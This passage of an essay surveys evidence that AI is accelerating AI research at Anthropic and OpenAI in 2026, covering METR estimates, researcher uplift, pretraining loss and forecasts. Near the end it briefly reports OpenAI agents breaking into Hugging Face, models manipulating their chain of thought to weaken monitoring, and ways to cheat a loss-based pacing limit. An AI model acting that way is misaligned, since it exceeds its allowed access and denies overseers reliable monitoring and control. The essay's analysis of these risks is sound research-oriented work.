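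Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and anyone worried about an AI race might welcome the redactions. But readers can judge only the benchmark analysis for themselves, and that analysis alone is compatible with anything from a very small speed-up to a near-tripling. They have to trust METR on the rest, and METR said this requires more trust than would be ideal. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw everything might have reached a different conclusion.

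An earlier report shows how much a redaction can change readers' impressions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2.

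The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In the papers for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models may have crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

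### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. The guess is very uncertain, and Anthropic has redacted the reasons for it. METR thought that other factors probably played a large part at first, in late 2025.

Anthropic staff disagreed in interviews with METR about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

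METR was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. But companies also use a lot of computing for experiments, to find out which ideas are worth putting into a full training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get through more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

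software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If labour and compute both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent attributes about 44 percent to AI's work, and Tadepalli also puts the share below half. This estimate assumes that Anthropic spent what it had reason to spend on experiments, but its actual spending may have been different. AI might also deserve some credit for the extra compute, since it made that compute worth buying.

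### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold, because progress also depends on things other than their work. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps.

The first step separates better methods from larger training runs. Cotra treats a model's capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit of growth a year, for a total of 2. For the total to double to 4 while training compute still contributes 1, methods must contribute 3, which means improving three times as fast as before. If methods used to supply two-thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for further uncertainty and uses 2 to 3.

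The second step separates the contribution of researchers' labour from that of the compute used for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, with an exponent of 0.5 on each, and that experiment compute grows no faster than before. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, a factor of 4 to 9.

The last step accounts for diminishing returns, which set in sooner when research goes faster. Hiring continues at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra roughly estimates that uplift must now be about 10.

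The size of the last step depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that after each year of ordinary progress, holding the same pace takes twice as much labour, and that normal hiring provides it. If methods have improved 2.5 times as fast as usual for six months, researchers have made 15 months of ordinary progress, nine months more than hiring allowed for. They need about 1.7 times as much labour to make up for the extra nine months, which raises the uplift from 6.3 to 10.5.

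Cotra describes an uplift of 10 as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This would help far more than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way.

The calculation greatly magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps to other estimates of the overall pace, again assuming that methods previously supplied between half and two-thirds of the growth.

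| Overall pace | Improvement in methods | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore becomes about 2 to 25. Tadepalli's objection also makes a large difference. If Anthropic increased its experiment compute as much as AI increased its labour, each would have to rise only 2.5 to 3 times to double the overall pace. That is still an impressive increase, but far less than tenfold.

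### Eight times as much code

Thomas Kwa, also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. (Merging code means accepting it into the company's shared programs.) He asked what this implies about research as a whole, since writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

In the simplest version, researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI doesn't speed up the other half. If the two kinds of work can partly substitute for each other (σ = 1), uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

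The uplift changes little even if σ is quite different. If σ is 0.5, code and other work are hard to substitute for each other, so researchers would spend less time coding as it got faster. To produce eight times as much code, they would have to write it 23 times as fast, and the time saved would give them an uplift of 2.75. If σ is 3, they would spend nearly all their time coding and would need to write code only 4.2 times as fast, for an uplift of about 3.1.

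The same reasoning gives some evidence about σ, which the growth models require but researchers can measure only indirectly. If code and other work had to go together in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code. If σ were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy, Anthropic's researchers would be writing code 114 times as fast and spending 3.5 percent of their time on it, a share Kwa finds implausibly low. A σ of at least 0.5 seems more likely, so the speed-up may be less limited than Amdahl's law implies.

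All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa considers several ways in which that could be wrong:

- AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. An earlier METR experiment suggested about 1.8 times as many, though with a wide margin of error. This would bring the uplift down to about 2.
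- People may write programs that they would never have bothered with before. Kwa has seen colleagues redo a project's entire statistical method just to check one result.
- Researchers may spend more time on code because it has become more fun.

Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding tools alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

Kwa's estimate is much lower than Cotra's 10, but it covers the spring, while Cotra's covers October, after stronger models had arrived. Kwa also counts only AI's help with coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

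Getting from there to 10 is difficult. With a σ of 0.5, infinitely fast coding would give an uplift of only 4 if the other half of the job stayed at human speed. With a σ of 1, researchers would have to produce 100 times as much code to reach 10. An uplift of 10 is therefore believable only if AI also greatly speeds up reading, planning and interpreting results. In April, Anthropic said the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". This may have changed by October, but it would have had to change quickly.

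The smaller uplift is still compatible with METR's assessment. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. If software used to supply half to two-thirds of the growth in capability, then capability now grows 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast overall, which is in the lower part of METR's range. If compute for experiments also increased, it could grow twice as fast.

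### Feeling faster and being faster

In October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average, an even higher figure than Cotra's. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to 10. But the figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, where people voted by adding emoji to a message. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

METR had good reason to be careful with such figures. In 2025 it ran an experiment with experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding which of their programming tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but on average it had made them about 20 percent slower.

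Kwa attributes part of this to inexperience with AI tools, which is not a problem at Anthropic. The tools of 2026 are also much better. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from a different group with different tools, but if Anthropic's staff made it, their estimate of 12 would fall to 8. The experiment mainly shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them.

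METR (2026) explained in February that repeating the experiment with its original design no longer worked. The design requires developers to do some of their tasks without AI, and more and more of them refused. Those who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so results from the remaining volunteers understate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part. Many developers now ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took.

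This follow-up's raw results gave some evidence of a speed-up. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

The remaining evidence comes from surveys, despite their flaws. In the spring, METR (2026) ran one that asked people separately about their speed and the value of their work. A person can finish tasks three times as fast without producing three times as much value if many of those tasks were not worth much. According to Kwa, the average self-reported uplift in the survey was about 2.

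Anthropic's survey in March gave a median estimate of a 4x productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called on the company to publish the question's wording and say how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar complaints about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample, its coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them.

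Nobody has measured uplift at Anthropic by experiment, and the available figures range from about 2 to 12. An uplift of around 3, combined with extra computing for experiments, fits most of the evidence even if AI hasn't transformed every part of the job. If the redacted evidence is as strong as METR implies, the true uplift could be considerably higher.

### Has the pace stopped rising?

METR's main figure compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since. It does not show whether the pace kept rising during the second period. Suppose that a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on an index and then gained 20 in one year. The next years could go very differently:

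| What happened | Year before | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unusually good model | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| One-time speed-up | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Continuing acceleration | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The unreleased models are evidence against the first row. They do much less to separate the second row from the third.

Kwa reports the figures for merged code by quarter, so they show more detail. The last column uses Kwa's simplest formula, the square root.

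| Quarter | Code per contributor, compared with 2021 to 2024 | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 |

So uplift was still rising in the spring of 2026, and AI had given Anthropic more than a one-time boost. But uplift rose by about half in the first of these steps and by only about a sixth in the second. The larger rise came when Mythos Preview arrived, so the increases may depend on when staff get a much better model. With only three quarters of data, we can't tell whether the slowdown means anything.

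Cotra points out that uplift must keep rising just to keep progress steady. In the illustration above, uplift would have to grow another 2.8-fold for each further year that methods improve at 2.5 times their old pace. If uplift grew as it did between the last two quarters in the table, it would rise about 1.9-fold a year, too little to sustain that pace, so progress would gradually slow. At the growth rate of the quarter before, uplift would rise more than fivefold a year and progress would accelerate.

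Revenue from better models could make up some of the shortfall by paying for more computing. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. This growth looks superexponential largely because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total relative to OpenAI, whose revenue had been growing three- to fourfold. If both companies kept growing at those rates, the combined rate would level off at about tenfold.

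### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra describes a feedback loop in which better models help researchers produce the next improvement sooner, and that improvement speeds them up further. If this keeps compounding, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A year could be enough to reach a singularity. If the pace of research doubled in the year to October 2026, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, infinitely many doublings would be complete by October 2027. If each doubling took a full year instead, the pace would keep rising, but in October 2027 it would be only four times its October 2025 level. METR's data cover at most one doubling, so we cannot tell from them which of these patterns Anthropic is following.

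Several things do support a fast extrapolation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. People who follow the subject closely had also expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In April Anthropic said its speed-up was well short of a doubling, and by late September it had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

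But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and "no obvious bottleneck" is a fairly weak finding about a process that has only recently sped up. Licklider would not have noticed the limit on how much a computer could speed him up while it was still taking over his clerical work. Anthropic's researchers may program an experiment in an hour instead of a day and still have to wait a week for the results. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so they may not capture slower progress at deciding what to try next, the ability that matters most if AI is to do research with less help.

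People might also choose to slow down. On 12 September, while METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so. The assessment suggests that his call had not yet made much difference at Anthropic.

### Who is designing the next Claude?

For now, people still design Anthropic's models, with a great deal of help from AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's main programs. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life", or early hints that it soon might. If METR is right, this assisted research has already substantially raised the growth rate of AI capability without AI designing its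 own successor.

It also looks much like the early stage that Good expected, in which programmers speed up their own work with better tools before any machine takes over the design. Anthropic's feedback loop is tighter because its researchers' main tool is also what they are trying to improve. As Claude becomes more intelligent, it can do more of the design work.

Cotra's extrapolation therefore provides little support for the idea that research could reach a singularity with people still in charge of it. Reaching superintelligence within a year would almost certainly require AI to take over most of the decisions people now make. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Todd from Anthropic's figures on automation, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year, at which point it would be designing its successor.

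The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads grew from almost nothing to about a quarter over much the same months in which METR found the acceleration. This makes it hard to tell how much of the extra speed came from better tools and how much from people handing their part of the work to AI. A rising pace would be stronger evidence for acceleration through assisted research if AI's share of the decisions stayed the same.

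## OpenAI in 2026: faster pretraining and the work people still do

METR's estimate for Anthropic relied heavily on benchmark scores, and there are fewer and fewer benchmark questions that the best models can't answer. OpenAI has published a record of how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict text, which mostly avoids this problem. It has also described in unusual detail how its researchers use AI agents, so there is evidence about both the pace of the work and who does it.

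### What pretraining loss measures

AI companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing working code. Pretraining loss measures only how well the first stage went.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every other token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. This average is the loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity. A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have a loss of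 0.

OpenAI's chief scientist considers this number key to understanding how AI advances. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. For instance, to predict the next line of a program reliably, a model has to learn something about what the program does.

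OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The table gives the losses that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports. Undoing the logarithm in each loss gives the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct token.

| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
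| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The first "groundbreaking results in mathematics" |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | "Further transformative capabilities", not yet seen |

The seemingly small rise from 40 to 47 percent separates GPT-4 from a model that could settle open problems in mathematics. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A falling loss is therefore good evidence that models are improving, but it doesn't reliably show what they will be able to do next.

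### Seven times as fast

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to the 0.76 of the model that did so well at mathematics would take nearly seven years at the first rate and less than one at the second.

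Standard scaling laws, which are formulas relating loss to the amount of computing in a training run, suggest that the fall in loss should have slowed down. They include a floor because some text is unpredictable even in principle, such as a random password in a program. Each tenfold increase in computing removes a fixed share of the loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.5, the loss is 0.9, and the share is a fifth, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.08, the second by 0.064, and the third by 0.051. So if a company's computing grows at a steady rate, its loss should fall by less each year.

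OpenAI's research did not necessarily become seven times as fast. The increase in computing that would produce the same fall in loss depends heavily on where the floor is, which nobody knows. If each tenfold increase in computing removes a fifth of the loss above the floor, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to using about six times as much computing if the floor is 0, but about 110 times as much if the floor is 0.5.

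The earlier rate is also a strange baseline, because most of the fall before 2026 seems to have come in one step of about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception because it was a larger model, and it scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. So METR's first line averages a jump and a long stall, and some of the progress in 2026 only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with a bigger model.

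The second line covers less than a year and only a few models. It is straight, so it describes a pace that rose once and then stayed the same. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's newest internal model. METR left that model out of the fit, but one more model would hardly be enough to tell whether the pace is still rising.

### Why the loss fell

Part of the bend may come from how OpenAI measured it. Ord worries that its shape is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which could make the models of 2024 and 2025 look worse than they were and the improvement since then look more sudden. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The test is also all code, so a model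 trained on more code would score better without necessarily improving at anything else.

OpenAI may also have used much more computing. Its chart plots each model's loss against its release date rather than the computing used to train it, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from better research and how much from bigger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against computing.

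A third possibility is that years of ordinary human research produced results all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the leading explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition together. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and used computing power it couldn't use well before. gw infers the later part of this account from public information and doesn't claim to be certain.

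Judging by recent years, better training data probably mattered too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing, and newer methods helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The result may not carry over to OpenAI's models, because small models gain more from carefully chosen data. Patel and Han also think better methods helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't detect.

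AI could have contributed to all of these except the measurement problems, but the timing makes it an unlikely cause of the first improvements. The loss began to fall faster in February 2026. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so work on those models must have started in 2025. In the first week of January 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used no agents at all, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026). Some other researchers may have used agents heavily by then, and many probably asked chatbots for help. But it is much more plausible that AI sped up the development of the models of late 2026 than that it started the trend. METR similarly thought that factors other than AI had played a large part at Anthropic in late 2025.

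OpenAI's record gives only dates and losses, which aren't enough to determine how much AI contributed. That would also require knowing how much computing each model used, which changes lowered the loss, who found them, and roughly how long finding them would have taken without AI.

### Loss and ability can part ways

A model can become more capable without getting better at prediction. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 seems to have come from such training after pretraining, while its pretraining loss hardly changed.

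If two capability indexes are right, OpenAI's models may have become much better predictors in 2026 without a matching jump in what they could do, at least so far. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the models' loss departs from its old trend, while the two indexes, ECI and MCI, do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens when they work on a task. However, METR did find faster progress on Anthropic's own version of ECI.

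### Three days of agent work for each human day

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company had set this goal a year earlier and judged by its own measurements that it had succeeded.

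Daily work changed quickly. By mid-August the median researcher used about $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from nothing in January. The top tenth used more than $7,000 worth (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Several teams stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems because agents now handled most of those problems.

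In total, the research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day that a person worked. OpenAI was measuring effort, although Kahn calls it three days of research output, and an agent can put a lot of effort into an experiment from which nobody learns anything. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human research labour. By Greenblatt's formula, software would then improve about 2.2 times as fast with the same computing for experiments. If half of the agents' work were useless, it would improve about 1.7 times as fast. Both figures are close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, although they come from very different evidence and a formula that may be wrong. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

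Agents are still unreliable on fairly short tasks. In November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents completed 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An intern that can do some tasks lasting several days may therefore still fail at many that last an afternoon. Suppose a project consists of five such tasks in a row, each with a 46 percent chance of success. If nobody steps in, all five will succeed about 2 percent of the time. A person who spots each failure and restarts the task can rescue most of these projects, so a little human attention is very valuable.

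### What people still choose and judge

At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed help from a person at least once. People also set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They leave very little of the high-level planning to agents.

This fits the study of unpublished NeurIPS papers that Salvaggio described, in which agents were much better at engineering than at choosing hypotheses. But it doesn't prove that agents couldn't plan research at OpenAI. Researchers may keep the planning because they enjoy it, or because a bad plan wastes more computing than bad code.

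Acceleration depends on how much human attention each piece of research requires. Suppose an agent does a task that would take a person eight hours, and a researcher spends half an hour describing it, answering a question and checking the result. In an eight-hour day, the researcher can supervise at most 16 such tasks, or 16 days' work, even if the agents finish instantly. Running several agents at once helps the researcher reach this limit but doesn't raise it. The limit rises if agents take on larger tasks for the same half hour of attention, and OpenAI says that agents are handling increasingly complex work and succeeding more often.

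OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI says people would supervise this system, but if they only supervised it and the research could continue without them, it would be designing its own successor.

### When checking becomes the slow part

People might also deliberately keep some of the work. In an essay that Kahn discusses, Pachocki wrote that the hard part of automating AI research is doing it in "a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". He expects progress to depend increasingly on companies' confidence that they can monitor their models. One of their main monitoring methods is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This is becoming less reliable because newer models can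 manipulate what they write and can do some complex tasks without writing anything.

In the growth models, research can keep accelerating only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking. Safety checks could make that share grow. Suppose a company takes six months to develop a model, including one month of checks by people. If AI makes the other five months of work ten times as fast, the cycle takes a month and a half, a quarter of the original time. But if the new model is so hard to understand that the checks take three months, the cycle takes three and a half months, which is less than twice as fast as before.

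OpenAI has already stopped some of its work for safety reasons. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning from 20 July to 6 August on models it planned to release. Some other work resumed under tighter controls, and some remained on hold. According to PyTorchKR, OpenAI also moved safety work to earlier stages of a model's development. The interruptions were short, but they show that a company can slow its own feedback loop when it is worried enough.

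Pachocki published the loss record partly to make a more lasting slowdown possible. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they understand their models better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but warned that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Lorica summarises the worry that companies under such a limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the time to find better training methods.

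Unused methods could also make the slowdown temporary. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the limit but warn that a company could catch up very quickly once it ended. They also show that cheating would be easy. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice this but might miss a subtler trick. More seriously, they find it plausible that today's pretrained models could become superhuman AI researchers with further training alone. If so, a limit on pretraining would not stop the most important feedback loop.

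### How long will the human work last?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects people to become dispensable very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers with no AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. Before METR's Anthropic assessment, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance before 2029.

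Under this definition, people can still be useful after AI is able to design its own successor. The definition compares AI alone with people alone, so a company could pass this point and still make faster progress with both. Successor design requires only that the company no longer need its researchers to continue.

This forecast changed very quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly. Their favourite method for predicting when AI would take over coding used uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They measured how long uplift minus 1 takes to double, then assumed that it keeps doubling at that rate. If AI makes programmers 3 times as fast, uplift minus 1 is 2. If that doubles every six months, programmers will be 5 times as fast after six months, 9 times after a year and 17 times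 after eighteen months. The assumption is reasonable while AI keeps taking over more of the job. If nothing could substitute for the tasks left to people, uplift would reach a ceiling, however smoothly it had been doubling.

In November the group relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If other causes raised the pace by 20 percent, AI would have to account for about a 1.7-fold increase to double it. With METR's full range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.1. At the low end, the case for such a dramatic update would be much weaker.

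Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who ran the experiment on training data with Han, also expects the human part to shrink quickly. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts Patel among those who shortened their forecasts after METR's report, with a new date of 2030 for superintelligence. Patel explained the change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), writing that AI should match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, partly because it has advanced so quickly in mathematics. Pachocki made a similar comparison when he wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

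The comparison with mathematical proof works better for pretraining than for most research. An AI can use a proof checker to see whether its proof is correct, and it can use the loss to see whether a change to the training improved the model's predictions. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data look like ones an automated researcher could have found just by testing. However, each test requires training a model, and what works on a small model may not work on a large one. A lower loss also doesn't show whether a model is safe to release.

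OpenAI seems to expect AI to take over research more slowly, since the automated researcher it hopes to have by March 2028 would still work under human supervision. If the AI Futures Project is right instead, there is only a year or so left to see how much research can accelerate while people still do it with AI's help.
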